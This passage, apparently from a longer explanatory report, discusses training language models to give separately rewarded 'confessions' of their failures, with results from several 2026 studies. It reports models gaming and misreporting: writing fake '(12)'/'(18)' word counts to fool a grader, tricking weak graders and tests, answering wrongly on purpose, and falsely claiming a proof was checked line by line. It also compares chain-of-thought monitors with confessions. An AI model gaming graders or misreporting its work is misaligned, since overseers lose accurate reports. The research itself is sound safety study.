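6. During training, a separate model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgments are accurate and the uncertainties are covered. This score has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it marked this instruction as not met and wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

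Rewarding the confession separately from the answer addresses the fear of disclosure that Puhan and colleagues described in human authors. A developer can guarantee that a confession never lowers the reward for the answer, whereas NeurIPS can only tell its reviewers not to penalize candor.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model should not learn to deceive the confession's grader as well. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a false confession would also fool its grader half the time, an honest confession has the higher expected reward as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time. Getting it accepted should be easy, because a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so.

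OpenAI supported this argument with an experiment that deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model learned to trick the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model had a 4.4% probability of breaking an instruction and not confessing. The tests covered behavior such as tricking graders, ignoring instructions and making up facts. As worded, the 4.4% is a share of all responses, not just those with violations. If the model had broken an instruction in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

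Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, instead of only expressing uncertainty. Results got worse on one test, which gave the model a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. In many of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted to the wrong answers but not to the reason for them.

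Other ways of rewarding candor have had mixed results. Smyth and colleagues note that after OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a small set of additional weights to report honestly and switching them off while the model does its main work. Training these weights then cannot change how the model behaves the rest of the time, as training for confessions might.

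### Errors that the system does not notice

Confessions fail mostly when the model misunderstands an instruction or fails to detect its own mistake. This is a serious limitation for research, where many errors are unintentional. An agent that accidentally lets test data into its training data will report that it kept them apart. The grader also lacks the true answer, so it may reward the mistaken confession.

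Smyth and colleagues saw this kind of error when they gave a model a single mathematical proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change. It also claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The model may have described the usual version of a familiar proof instead of the one in the file. If so, asking it to confess would probably not have helped.

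Barak and colleagues also warn that a confession's fixed structure may miss problems its designers did not anticipate. They suggest reading the model's chain of thought as well, the working notes it writes before it answers. In many of their preliminary comparisons, a monitor that read these notes did better than one that read confessions, though some of the tests were poorly suited to confessions.

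Some errors begin in the tools that an agent uses. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave agents tools whose output was worded either misleadingly or clearly. An agent overclaims if, for example, it concludes from a search that returned 20 documents that the archive contains only 20. With misleading wording, agents overclaimed in 62–100% of their answers, depending on the type of error. Clear wording reduced this to 8% for errors about the scope of a result, 20% for estimates presented as certain, and zero for incomplete counts. Errors about where an identifier came from hardly changed, still appearing in 94% of answers.
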